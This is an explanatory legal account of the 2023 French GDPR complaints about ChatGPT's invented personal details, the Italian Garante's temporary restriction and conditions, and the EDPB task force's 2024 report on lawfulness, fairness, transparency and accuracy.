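# The French complaints about ChatGPT and the European data protection task force

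## The complaints and the authority's duties

In the spring of 2023, France's data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), received five complaints about ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released the previous November. The complainants relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of personal data, in force since 2018. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, including information the person has already made public.

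Each EU country has a supervisory authority, a national regulator that enforces the GDPR. Besides the CNIL, the most important in this history are the Garante in Italy and the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in Ireland. The national authorities are members of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which publishes guidelines on the regulation and settles certain disputes between them. The authorities hold the "controller" to account, which is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. According to the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), the controller for ChatGPT was a US company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC.

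### Five complaints in two weeks

The complaints came in the days after the Garante announced its temporary ban on ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. On 5 April the CNIL confirmed that it had received two, according to *ChatGPT faces growing scrutiny in Europe* (2023), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post. By 13 April it had received five and opened a formal procedure, Khaleej Times reported.

Zoé Vilain of Janus International, a campaign group, filed the first complaint. She wrote that when she tried to sign up for a ChatGPT account, OpenAI did not ask her to consent to any general terms of use or privacy policy.

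The second complaint came from David Libeau, a developer who had found information about himself in ChatGPT's answers. When he asked for more, he wrote, "the algorithm started to make up stories about me", including websites he had never created and online events he had never organised. According to his blog post from about the same time, *ChatGPT will probably never comply with GDPR*, he first asked who had created the Hacked font, a typeface inspired by the logo of the game *Watch Dogs*. ChatGPT correctly named David Libeau, a graphic designer based in France. He then asked what else this person had done, and the chatbot produced a fake biography. Sometimes it also got the surname wrong, writing "Libeskind" until he had it generate the answer again. He thought the training text contained only a little about him, from press coverage, and that the model filled the gap with likely-sounding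 words. A few prompts by one person can't show how often this happens, but a GDPR complaint doesn't need an error rate because it concerns one person's data.

Éric Bothorel, a member of the French parliament, complained that ChatGPT had invented details of his life, including his date of birth and job history. He told the broadcaster BFMTV that the point was to make OpenAI comply with the GDPR (Asokan, 2023, *European Scrutiny of ChatGPT Grows as Probes Increase*). He did not want the service banned. Libeau took much the same view and regarded a halt as a last resort.

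Press coverage from that April does not name the other two complainants, and it quotes or summarises the filings without reproducing them. Blocman's legal note, *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies* (2023), also counts five complaints and identifies only Bothorel. The legal analysis below therefore covers three of the five complaints, and for two of those it relies on a sentence or two of reported fact.

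### What the allegations amount to in law

Marie-Laure Denis, the CNIL's president, later told members of parliament that an investigation of a system like ChatGPT has to proceed on three levels: the chat interface, the database of training text, and the underlying trained model (Denis, 2023, *Audition devant la Commission des lois de l'Assemblée nationale*). Together, the three known complaints concern all three levels.

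| Allegation | Part of the service | GDPR duties at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Vilain: no request to accept terms or a privacy policy | Sign-up | Information (Article 13); possibly a legal basis (Article 6) |
| Libeau: the system held information about him | Training data and model | Legal basis (Article 6); access (Article 15); erasure (Article 17); objection (Article 21) |
| Libeau: invented websites and events | Answers | Accuracy (Article 5); rectification (Article 16) |
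| Bothorel: wrong birth date and job history | Answers | Accuracy (Article 5); rectification (Article 16) |

Vilain's complaint about not being asked to consent to a privacy policy mainly concerns the duty to inform. The GDPR requires a company that collects data from people to tell them, at that moment, who is using the data, for what purpose and on what legal ground, and what rights they have. It does not require their consent to a privacy policy. Consent is only one of six possible legal grounds for using data. Another is legitimate interest, which allows use without consent where the use is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. The complaint therefore concerns the legal basis only if OpenAI relied on consent. Denis also emphasized the duty to inform. In the interface, she wanted to check that users know what happens to the text they submit, can object to its later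 reuse and can obtain access to it.

Training data raises a harder problem, because the people concerned may never have visited the site. OpenAI built its models largely on text from public websites, which companies collect automatically by web scraping. People named in that text get no sign-up notice, and nobody has asked for their consent. Libeau's font question is decent evidence that the training data included some text about him. He concluded that an operator must be able to find every occurrence of a name in the training set and in the model's output, since otherwise it cannot honour the right of access. He also wanted a list of sources with each answer, a way to edit or retrain the model without a given person's data, and safeguards to stop it from generating the names of people who object. Denis agreed that people must be able to exercise their rights of access, rectification and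 erasure over training databases, even where the text was freely available online. She was more cautious about notifying them, saying only that they should "ideally" know.

OpenAI had responded to the Italian ban by blocking Italian internet addresses. In Libeau's view, this did not stop the use of Italians' data, because the models still handled it for users everywhere else. A better sign-up page would not have addressed his complaint either.

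The complaints about false answers rest on the accuracy principle, the duty to keep personal data accurate and to correct or erase what is wrong. One reader of Libeau's post rejected the whole approach, arguing that a language model stores no record of anyone. In the reader's account, the model splits a name into fragments, spreads what it has learned across all its parameters and generates probable sentences, which OpenAI warns every user to check. The reader concluded that demanding rectification mistakes a text generator for a file. Libeau replied that a name split into pieces is still personal data, and that probabilities attached to an identifiable person are also data about that person.

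Libeau seems to be right about the answers. A sentence that gives Éric Bothorel's date of birth is a statement about an identifiable man, however the machine produced it, and the accuracy principle would have nothing to apply to if false statements fell outside the law. The reader's technical point is a stronger objection to the remedy. Denis herself told parliament that rectifying data inside a trained model was technically impossible because it would require retraining the model completely. She said that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had 175 billion parameters. She suggested add-on modules that correct the model's errors instead. In slides he presented for the CNIL that June, Vallet (2023) also mentioned filters that act on the system's output without changing the model.

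A year later, it was unclear whether OpenAI could do even that. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) described a complaint that the privacy group noyb filed in Austria for its founder, Max Schrems, over another wrong date of birth. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it could not prevent ChatGPT from generating inaccurate information or correct it. Schrems had first asked the company to stop, so he could complain about a refusal as well as an error. Together, these give a regulator stronger grounds to act than the error alone, which is all that the reports of Bothorel's complaint describe.

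### What the CNIL owed the complainants

Under Article 77 of the GDPR, anyone who believes that the use of their personal data breaches the regulation may complain to a supervisory authority. The authority must keep the complainant informed of progress and the outcome, including the possibility of going to court. Article 57 also requires it to handle each complaint and investigate its subject "to the extent appropriate", within a reasonable period. The regulation does not define a complaint or set a deadline for deciding one.

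An authority can also open a case without a complaint, as Spain's did with OpenAI on the day the CNIL announced its procedure. The French complaints therefore did not add to the CNIL's powers, but they did create an obligation towards the complainants and supply facts to check.

Under Article 58, the authority can order a controller to hand over information and can carry out audits. According to the EDPB, national authorities used these two powers to investigate OpenAI. If the authority finds a breach, it can issue a reprimand, order the company to comply, order the correction or erasure of data, restrict or ban the processing, or impose a fine. The maximum fine for breaches of the basic principles or of individual rights is 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The CNIL therefore had the power to order compliance, which Bothorel preferred to a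 ban.

Under Article 78, a complainant can take the authority to court if it fails to handle the complaint, or if three months pass without news of its progress or outcome. A letter reporting that the inquiry continues counts as news of progress, so the three-month rule protects complainants from silence much more than from delay. A complainant can also challenge a decision to close the case, which in France means applying to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. The *Mémoire en requête* (2024), an application to that court in an unrelated matter, contests the CNIL's closure of a complaint about a telecoms operator 16 days after the complaint was opened. Article 79 also lets people sue the controller directly, without waiting for a regulator.

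The phrase "to the extent appropriate" matters a good deal given the CNIL's workload. *Réponses de Marie Laure Denis au questionnaire* reports that complaints rose from 7,300 in 2016 to 16,000 in 2023, and that the CNIL aimed to answer every one. The five complaints about ChatGPT were a tiny share of that, but they raised questions that the CNIL had not yet settled. The CNIL's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), an action plan dated 16 May, confirmed the procedure against OpenAI and acknowledged that the legal framework for training and using generative AI might need clarifying. It promised guidance on scraped data, accuracy and individual rights, starting that summer. In its inspections, the CNIL planned to check whether companies had assessed the risks in advance, informed people, and arranged for them to exercise their rights. It was investigating OpenAI while still working out in detail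 what the law required of the company, which may be why the only timetable it gave in April, in a statement that Asokan quoted, ran from "a few weeks" to "several months".

### Why every national authority could act

For most large technology companies, the CNIL would not have run the case. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, a company established in the EU deals mainly with one lead authority on cross-border matters, the one in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. That authority coordinates the investigation.

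The EDPB's *Guidelines 8/2022 on identifying a controller or processor's lead supervisory authority* (2023) explain how to identify the lead authority. The processing must be cross-border, which means that it either takes place in the context of establishments in several member states, or takes place in the context of a single EU establishment and substantially affects people in more than one member state. Such effects include reputational damage. The next step is to locate the company's main establishment. This is normally its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides why and how to use the data and has the power to carry out those decisions. In one of the EDPB's examples, a food retailer with shops in several countries makes all its decisions about marketing data at its Rotterdam headquarters, so the Dutch authority leads.

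A company cannot choose its regulator just by naming an address. It must prove where it takes the relevant decisions, and other authorities can contest its claim. If it takes those decisions entirely outside Europe, the guidelines advise it to designate an EU establishment that has the authority to carry them out and enough assets to bear liability. Without such a designation, there is no lead authority.

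When one authority leads a case, the other authorities concerned still have a say in it. An authority is "concerned" if the company has an establishment on its territory, if the processing substantially affects residents there, or if someone has lodged a complaint with it. The five complaints alone would have given the CNIL a say in a case led by the Irish authority or any other.

In April 2023 OpenAI had no lead data protection authority in the EU. It had no establishment there, as the law firm William Fry's *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB regulatory insights from taskforce report* notes, and did not set one up in Ireland until February 2024. Under guidelines that the EDPB adopted in final form on 28 March 2023, eight days before the CNIL confirmed the first two complaints, a company without an EU establishment must deal with the local authority in every member state where it is active. Appointing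 a representative in one of them does not change that.

The CNIL was therefore fully competent to investigate how ChatGPT affected people in France and to penalise OpenAI, without waiting for another authority to act. Every other authority had the same powers in its own country. But the GDPR's formal procedures for cooperating and resolving disagreements apply only to controllers with a European establishment, so they could not stop two authorities from examining the same model and reaching opposite conclusions.

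## Acting alone or coordinating in spring 2023

Because OpenAI had no lead authority in the EU, each national regulator could decide in April 2023 whether to restrict ChatGPT immediately, on preliminary findings, or leave it running while it investigated. Italy's Garante restricted the service first and investigated afterwards. France's CNIL and Spain's Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD) investigated without restricting it. All three took part in the task force on ChatGPT that the EDPB launched on 13 April, so Italy and France differed less over cooperation than over whether to leave the service running during an investigation.

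### Italy's urgent order

The Italian case began after a software bug on 20 March 2023 showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. The bug may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which closed the case, the authority opened an inquiry on its own initiative after press reports of the bug. OpenAI had notified the Irish DPC on 23 March and later said it had assumed the DPC would share the information with the other authorities, including Italy's.

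The order of 30 March covered more than the leak. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not properly informed users or the people whose data it had collected for training, that it had no legal basis for that training, and that some of the personal data in ChatGPT's answers was wrong. It also objected that OpenAI did not check ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13. Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing* (2023) notes that the missing age checks were pivotal in the decision to issue the order. In the press coverage of the French complaints, nobody raises child protection. The CNIL may therefore have had a weaker case for urgency, at least on the facts in the complaints.

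The Garante used its power under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR to restrict processing. Its president adopted the order alone under an emergency procedure. Il Foglio (2023) reported that the order would lapse unless the authority's four-member panel confirmed it within a month, and the panel did so on 8 April. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and the company blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy.

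This procedure allowed the Garante to act ten days after the leak, but with little evidence. Clifford Chance points out that the order was an interim decision based on preliminary findings. The Garante sent OpenAI its first request for information on 4 April, five days after restricting the service.

### The conditions for resuming service

OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April, and its managers spoke to the panel by video two days later. In letters of 6 and 7 April, the company asked the authority to lift the restriction. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) instead set nine conditions, under its power to order companies to comply with the GDPR. The Garante would suspend the restriction once OpenAI had met the first seven conditions. The table combines the two conditions on objecting to training.

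| Condition | Deadline | OpenAI's response in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A notice about training and individual rights, for users and non-users | 30 April | New text in the privacy policy and help centre |
| A way for users and non-users to object to training on their data | 30 April | An online form for people in Europe, and an opt-out for users |
| Correction of false personal data in answers, or erasure if correction is impossible | 30 April | Requests by email or form; research on correction still under way |
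| A link to the notice before sign-up | 30 April | Links on the home, login and registration pages |
| Consent or legitimate interest, instead of contract, as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Legitimate interest |
| An age gate that excludes minors by declared age | 30 April | A date-of-birth check for new users; existing users declare their age |
| A plan for verifying age | 31 May, with use from 30 September | A contract with Yoti, an age-verification company |
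| A media campaign, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Newspaper notices and an interview, without prior agreement |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and the Garante allowed the service to resume that day. The restriction had lasted about four weeks. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) quotes a statement in which the Garante said that OpenAI had made the additional information available to users and non-users across Europe, and in some cases outside it. The order, which applied only in Italy, had therefore also changed what OpenAI offered people in France.

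The Garante accepted less than it had asked for. It had wanted the age gate to exclude everyone who declared an age under 18, but OpenAI admitted teenagers of 13 to 17 who said a parent had consented, and nobody checked the stated age or the consent. OpenAI gave people a way to submit requests about false answers and said it was still studying how to correct them. Its choice of legitimate interest as a legal basis also left a legal question open. In its press release of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante had reserved the right to examine whichever basis the company chose.

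The remaining two conditions caused more trouble. On 15 May OpenAI placed notices in *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and *La Repubblica* published an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Three days later the Garante objected that it had not agreed to any of this beforehand. OpenAI then proposed messages on national radio and television. In June the Garante replied that the plans fell below its expectations and were unlikely to reach the intended audience, and it refused to let the campaign use its logo.

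The age checks took until the autumn. OpenAI suggested several methods, including Italy's public digital identity system, and the Garante told the company to choose for itself. By November OpenAI had settled on having Yoti estimate a user's age from a selfie, scan an identity document or check a credit card through a small temporary charge. Yoti would give OpenAI only a session number and the result. OpenAI adopted this system only for users in Italy.

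Meanwhile the Garante continued its investigation and sent OpenAI a second round of questions on 6 October. OpenAI replied that more than 99 per cent of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large free collection of web pages. It said it could not exclude personal information in advance, because the model needed it to learn how language works and to understand users' questions. When someone requested a correction, OpenAI said, it tried to fix the error, for example through further training, and if that failed it kept the person's information out of the answers altogether. These replies bear directly on the complaints of Libeau and Bothorel. The Garante obtained them through its ordinary power to request information, which the CNIL also had.

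### France's investigation and the CNIL's reasons

When the CNIL announced its control procedure on 13 April, a national investigation under its own powers, ChatGPT remained available in France. In its action plan of 16 May, the CNIL described the EDPB's group as working "in parallel" to give the authorities a coordinated approach and a harmonised analysis of what OpenAI did with personal data. This coordination did not replace the French investigation, and the CNIL still had to answer the five complainants itself.

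The plan does not discuss a ban, so the CNIL's reasons for leaving the service available must partly be inferred. The CNIL comes closest to explaining them when it admits that the rules for generative AI needed clarifying. Many organisations had told it they were unsure how the GDPR applied, especially to training. If the CNIL was also unsure what the law required, it had good reason to be careful about banning a service for breaking it.

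In *IA génératives*, the slides he presented for the CNIL on 5 June, Vallet (2023) listed as an open question whether a false statement about someone in ChatGPT's answers breaches the GDPR. He also asked whether the right to be forgotten, which people already use to have search engines remove results about them, could extend to language models. He thought the comparison with search engines was only partly apt, since a language model has many more uses than an index of websites.

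Vallet also observed that the Garante's work had focused on the user interface. This is slightly unfair, because the Italian conditions also gave non-users a way to object to the use of their data in training. But he had identified a real limit of urgent action. Within three weeks, a company can add a notice or an online form, but it can't redesign a training set, and a regulator can't work out what the redesign should look like.

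Legal uncertainty less convincingly justifies patience over Vilain's complaint about sign-up, because the duty to inform people when collecting their data was already clear. The Garante found that on 30 March OpenAI's privacy policy existed only in English, and that new users could not read it from a link in the sign-up process before entering their details. The CNIL could have ordered OpenAI to fix this by a set date without restricting the service. By the end of April the Italian conditions had made such an order largely unnecessary.

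The CNIL's general enforcement policy also pointed towards patience. Marie-Laure Denis wrote in her foreword to the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2023* (2024) that she would continue to favour bringing organisations into compliance over punishing them, with support coming before sanctions. The passage describes the authority's work as a whole and does not mention OpenAI. In 2023 the CNIL carried out 340 inspections and issued 168 formal notices to comply, but only 42 sanctions.

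Jean-Noël Barrot, France's digital minister, openly opposed a ban. Blocman reports that he preferred to regulate new technology so that it respects French principles. The CNIL is an independent authority that takes no instructions from ministers, so his view can't be taken as the CNIL's reasons, even though the outcome suited him.

The French approach produced guidance. On 11 October 2023 the CNIL opened a consultation on building training datasets, and its annual report lists seven practical guides on applying the GDPR to developing AI systems. The CNIL planned further guides on individual rights and security for 2024. In June 2025 it published guidance on legitimate interest and web scraping. Under that guidance, legitimate interest can be a legal basis for training on scraped data if the developer takes safeguards such as filtering out data it does not need.

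This was the part of the CNIL's work most relevant to Libeau, whose complaint concerned the use of public web text. It came more than two years after he complained and did not decide his case. But general guidance applies to every developer that trains models on personal data, whereas the Garante's conditions bound only OpenAI.

### How the task force worked

Spain had asked for a European discussion before the CNIL announced its procedure. According to Telecinco's *España inicia una investigación a OpenAI, propietaria de ChatGPT* (2023), the AEPD asked the EDPB in the first week of April to put ChatGPT on the agenda of its next plenary meeting. It argued that worldwide processing with a significant effect on people's rights called for harmonised action across Europe. The AEPD opened a preliminary investigation on the day of the meeting and, like the CNIL, did not wait for the others to agree.

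The minutes of the EDPB's 13 April meeting, *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), list the subject under "any other business". The Garante reported on its action, and the members discussed how to enforce the GDPR consistently. They then decided to create a task force to exchange information and encourage cooperation on possible enforcement against OpenAI. The secretariat was to ask which authorities wanted to join. A source at one national authority told Reuters that member states hoped to align their policies, but that this would take time.

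At the same meeting, the EDPB used a much stronger procedure against another company. The Irish DPC, as lead authority for Meta, had drafted a decision on Facebook's transfers of data to the United States, and several other authorities had objected to it. According to its press release (EDPB, 2023), the board settled whether the final decision had to include a fine or an order to comply. The DPC then had one month to adopt a decision on that basis. The EDPB could not use this procedure for OpenAI because there was no draft decision from a lead authority.

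The task force, by contrast, could not investigate in its own name, bind a national authority or impose a fine. If the Garante had insisted on consent for training while the CNIL accepted legitimate interest, the task force could have discussed the disagreement but not settled it. PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) notes that even the task force's later report on ChatGPT gave only preliminary views and did not prejudge any authority's investigation.

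The task force's most practical product was a shared questionnaire. The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do* reports that several authorities sent it to OpenAI. It covered the legal basis, transparency, security, how long OpenAI kept data, and individual rights. Without a common list, authorities were likely to duplicate each other's work. In Germany, Hesse's data protection authority was already seeking much of the same information as the Garante, according to Clyde & Co's *ChatGPT faces further investigation from the EU and Beyond* (2023). Common questions also make the answers easier to compare, although each authority still has to decide what the answers mean under the law.

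The EDPB specified the task force's mandate only on 16 January 2024. In its later report the EDPB lists three tasks:

- to exchange information about contacts with OpenAI and ongoing enforcement;
- to help authorities coordinate what they said publicly about that enforcement;
- to identify quickly the issues that needed a common approach.

According to the EDPB's *89th Plenary meeting* (2024), 18 members voted to keep the task force's mandate limited to ChatGPT and 12 wanted to include other generative AI tools, with one abstention. The majority also agreed to publish a report on the group's work. MLex's *AI companies see EU data protection authorities set up AI enforcement task force* reports that the EDPB later widened the task force to cover AI enforcement more generally.

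### Results by the end of 2023

The Italian order brought changes much faster than coordination did. Some of them might have come without it, since OpenAI told the Garante that it had begun documenting its legitimate interest in January 2023 and had updated its privacy policy on 14 March. But that policy contained nothing for people who did not use ChatGPT. OpenAI published information for them, along with a form for objecting to training, within weeks of the Garante's demand. Without that demand, it probably would not have published both so quickly.

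People in France shared some of these benefits without losing access to the service. OpenAI now showed its privacy policy at sign-up, the step Vilain had complained about. Libeau gained a form for objecting to training, and Bothorel could at least ask OpenAI to erase false information. Neither Libeau nor Bothorel got what he had sought in his complaint, which for Bothorel was a correct date of birth. The CNIL had announced no corrective measure against OpenAI by the end of the year.

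The argument for consistency is harder to judge, because no other EU authority imposed a competing set of conditions. The age checks give some idea of the drawbacks of acting alone. OpenAI built a system for Italy because Italy demanded one, and children elsewhere in Europe did not get the same protection. If several countries had demanded different systems, the company would have had to run them side by side or withdraw from some markets.

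Cooperation had produced little that the public could see. The task force had published no findings by December, and the EDPB's wider work on generative AI moved slowly too. Its members had agreed in April 2023 to prepare a mandate for an expert group on the subject, but in January 2024 they were still deciding who should draft the request for one. Sharing information may still have helped the investigators. Vallet's slides from June already included OpenAI's admission to the Garante that it could not correct data inside the model, though the CNIL could have learned this from public statements.

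Authorities could join the task force without giving up urgent measures. After service resumed in Italy, the Garante said its review would continue within the European group, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023). It also kept its own case open and formally notified OpenAI of alleged breaches on 26 January 2024, ten days after the EDPB's vote. That notice led to a fine, which a Rome court later annulled.

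## How the 2024 report tested ChatGPT against the law

The task force's report is dated 23 May 2024, and the EDPB posted it on its website the next day. It covers the investigations from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 until February 2024.

The task force called its conclusions preliminary views. National investigations were still running, so it could not yet describe their results in full. It offered its findings as a "common denominator" among the authorities, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. The authorities may have disagreed or lacked the facts on points the report does not cover. The report makes no formal finding of infringement against OpenAI, and the CNIL remained free to judge the five French complaints more or less strictly. William Fry treats the report as a starting framework for developers, not as formal guidance.

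### Lawfulness at each stage

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis, and running a chatbot involves several such uses. The task force split them into five stages, which the law firm Philip Lee lists.

| Stage | What OpenAI does | What the task force looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Scrapes websites or reuses existing datasets | Limits on sources and types of data |
| Pre-processing | Filters the text | Deletion or anonymisation of personal data |
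| Training | Adjusts the model to the text | A legal basis, with safeguards already in place |
| Prompts and answers | Takes in users' text and generates replies | Fairness, accuracy and clear warnings |
| Training on prompts | Reuses what users type or upload | A clear notice about this use |

The stages affect different people, so a legal basis can be valid at one stage but not at another. Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report* notes that OpenAI relied on legitimate interest both for scraping and for training on users' content.

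A company that relies on legitimate interest must pass a three-part test. First, it must identify an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real, not speculative. Second, it must show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest and that no less intrusive method would do. Third, it must weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses, taking account of what they could reasonably expect. The task force set out these three parts, but the fuller definitions come from the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which followed in December and dealt with AI models in general.

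The first part is fairly easy for OpenAI to meet, since the opinion names a conversational assistant as a possible legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show. OpenAI had told the Garante that its models needed personal information to learn how language works. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* adds that such information helps the models recognise public figures, which is a decent reason to train on text about well-known politicians. The argument about language is weaker for private people, because an invented name would teach a model much the same thing.

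On the balancing test, the task force gave safeguards a "special role", because they reduce the effect on the people concerned and can tip the balance in the company's favour. 5 Essex Chambers' *First GDPR compliance report by the European ‘ChatGPT Taskforce’* (2024) quotes its suggestions for web scraping:

- define precisely what to collect;
- leave out certain categories of data;
- leave out certain sources, such as public social media profiles;
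- delete or anonymise scraped personal data before training.

OpenAI has to prove that its safeguards work. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) reports that OpenAI told the Garante it excluded websites with large volumes of personal data, avoided the dark web and used a Microsoft tool to remove personal information. An investigator following the task force's approach would also want to know how much personal data got through, which OpenAI could measure on samples.

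The GDPR protects some data more strictly, including data about health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin and political opinions. A company may use these "special categories" only if it has a legal basis and one of a short list of exceptions also applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly" made public. The task force accepted that this could in principle apply to scraped data, but it did not think public access to a page was enough. The person must have intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the information public. For example, a scraper might copy a politician's own website, where she announces her party, and a newspaper article that reports her illness without her agreement. The exception could cover her party but not her illness, because she did not choose to make the illness public.

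The task force conceded that checking each dataset case by case was not realistic at this scale. According to The Decoder, it wanted OpenAI to filter out sensitive data both during and after collection, but filters miss things. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on processing sensitive data, unless an exception applies. Read strictly, that ruling could make a web-scale training set unlawful because of one sentence about someone's illness.

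### Fairness and transparency

The fairness principle forbids processing that is unjustifiably harmful, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading. The task force concluded that a company must not pass its risks on to the people whose data it uses. OpenAI therefore cannot rely on a clause in its terms that makes users responsible for what they type. Anyone who opens a chatbot to the public should assume that people will eventually enter personal data, and OpenAI remains responsible for that data even if its terms prohibit entering it. According to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, the task force acknowledged OpenAI's plans on this point but had not yet examined them.

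5 Essex Chambers reads the rule as also barring companies from making users responsible for avoiding misleading or discriminatory answers. The task force's example concerned prompts, but extending the rule to answers seems reasonable because users have even less control over those.

Transparency duties depend on where the data came from. OpenAI collects prompts directly from users, so it must inform them "clearly and demonstrably" if it uses the prompts for training. A company that scrapes text need not notify each person if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and the task force accepted that this exemption could apply if the company met its conditions.

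The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which it adopted in July 2026 for public consultation, describe two cases. In one, a developer scrapes social media pages and forums going back 20 years, leaving out pages that directly identify people, and can publish a notice instead of contacting everyone. In the other, a developer scrapes the discussions of a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, and must inform each of them. OpenAI's training data is closer to the first case in scale, but ChatGPT has clearly learned about some people by name.

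### Why warnings do not satisfy the accuracy principle

The GDPR requires data to be accurate for the purpose they serve. OpenAI's best argument on accuracy is that the purpose of training is to produce a model that writes text, not to keep a register of facts. The task force accepted this description of training, but added that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as factually accurate, "including information relating to individuals" (quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*).

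The task force wanted OpenAI to explain that the model generates text from probabilities and has limited reliability. It also wanted OpenAI to tell users explicitly that an answer can be grammatical and still be biased or made up, a point the Garante repeated in its 2024 decision.

The task force thought such warnings useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". This finding covers only the measures OpenAI took for transparency, and leaves open whether others, such as further training or filters, might be enough. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) described it more broadly, as a finding that OpenAI's efforts against false output fell short. The task force was right about the warnings. The same warning appears with true and false answers, so it does not help a reader tell them apart, and it does not correct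 false information about the person concerned.

Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn’t Store Your Data?* argues that noyb, the group behind the Austrian complaint, takes data protection law too far. That objection has some force for answers too absurd for anyone to believe, but a wrong date of birth is more troublesome because it looks just like a right one.

### A politician with the wrong birth date

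A chatbot might say that a member of parliament was born on 9 October 1966 when she was born on 4 March 1961. Bothorel's complaint to the CNIL cited an error of this kind.

An investigator would first confirm that the false date is personal data, as it was in Bothorel's case. The EDPB later recognised that people may extract both accurate and inaccurate personal data from a model, because the model infers the data statistically.

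The investigator would then look at the legal basis for each stage. The politician's date of birth is probably on the parliament's website. It is not sensitive, and someone in her position should expect others to copy it, so collecting it is easier to justify than collecting a private person's. But the training text may well have contained the right date, and collecting it lawfully would not excuse ChatGPT for giving a wrong one.

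Fairness and transparency add less here. If the company warns users that answers may be made up, it has done much of what the task force wanted on transparency. Even with that warning, under the broader reading of fairness, it cannot blame a user for believing the date.

The date is inaccurate under the accuracy principle, and the warning does not change that. The task force did not specify how many errors the law allows or how much a company must do to prevent them. The investigator would have to judge both from the company's evidence, including any tests of how often the model gets such facts wrong.

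The politician might ask OpenAI to correct her date of birth. The task force insisted that people must be able to exercise their rights easily, and noted that OpenAI suggests erasure when it cannot correct an answer for technical reasons. In practice, the chatbot might then refuse to give her date of birth or to discuss her at all. The task force asked OpenAI to keep improving how it handles such requests, but did not decide whether erasure is an adequate substitute for correction.

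Removing the false date is arguably enough, because the accuracy principle allows a company to erase false data as well as correct it, and a date that no longer appears can't mislead anyone. But the politician asked for the correct date, and the GDPR gives her a separate right to rectification. She may also be worse off if a service that voters use stops providing information about her.

Blocking an answer may not count as erasure. According to the EDPB, information from training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and come out later. A filter that blocks "When was she born?" might miss "How old was she when she entered parliament?"

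Blocking therefore seems acceptable as a stopgap. It may satisfy the accuracy principle if it works reliably, but it doesn't give the politician the correction she requested. The company would need strong evidence that it could not provide one, especially since the task force wrote that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". Fixing one date may not require retraining the model. Denis had suggested add-on modules that correct errors, and a chatbot could look up the date in a reliable source before answering.

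### Whether legitimate interest can cover scraping

The report's largest gap is the legal basis for scraping. The task force described the test and the safeguards that would help OpenAI pass it, but did not decide whether OpenAI passed or whether any company could. A year after the task force began, Global Relay found "more questions than answers" and thought the task force was not close to giving the advice that national authorities were reportedly waiting for.

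The task force's defence was that investigations were pending. A joint verdict would have prejudged them. This is a good reason not to rule on OpenAI, but a weaker one for leaving the general question open, since the EDPB addressed it seven months later without ruling on any company. Disagreement among the national authorities probably played a part as well. When the Irish DPC requested Opinion 28/2024 that September, it told the EDPB that the authorities had no harmonised position on the issues. 5 Essex Chambers is more generous to the task force and sees the list of safeguards as the start of a way for AI companies to comply.

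The EDPB adopted the opinion on 17 December 2024. National authorities should take "utmost account" of it when they investigate, so it carries more weight than the report, but they still assess each case on its facts. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* interprets the opinion as confirming that legitimate interest can generally be a basis for developing and deploying AI models. To rely on it, a developer must still pass all three parts of the test.

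Privacy advocates had argued that OpenAI's GPT models were too general to pass the legal test, according to Fortune's *Europe's privacy watchdogs tell AI companies what they must do* (2024). OpenAI developed them without a specific use in mind, and people find new uses long after release. When the purpose is that open, it is hard to show which personal data it requires. The EDPB's example of a conversational assistant is a better answer to this objection for ChatGPT than for a model that other companies can adapt to almost any use.

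The opinion also limited when developers can avoid the GDPR by calling a model anonymous. The chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set, or of obtaining it through ordinary questions, must be insignificant. A chatbot that gives out politicians' dates of birth would have difficulty meeting this standard. However, unlawful training does not automatically make later use of a model unlawful. If the same company trains and runs a model that still contains personal data, authorities must judge the effect of the unlawful training case by case. If the company has anonymised the model, the original breach should not affect whether later use is lawful.

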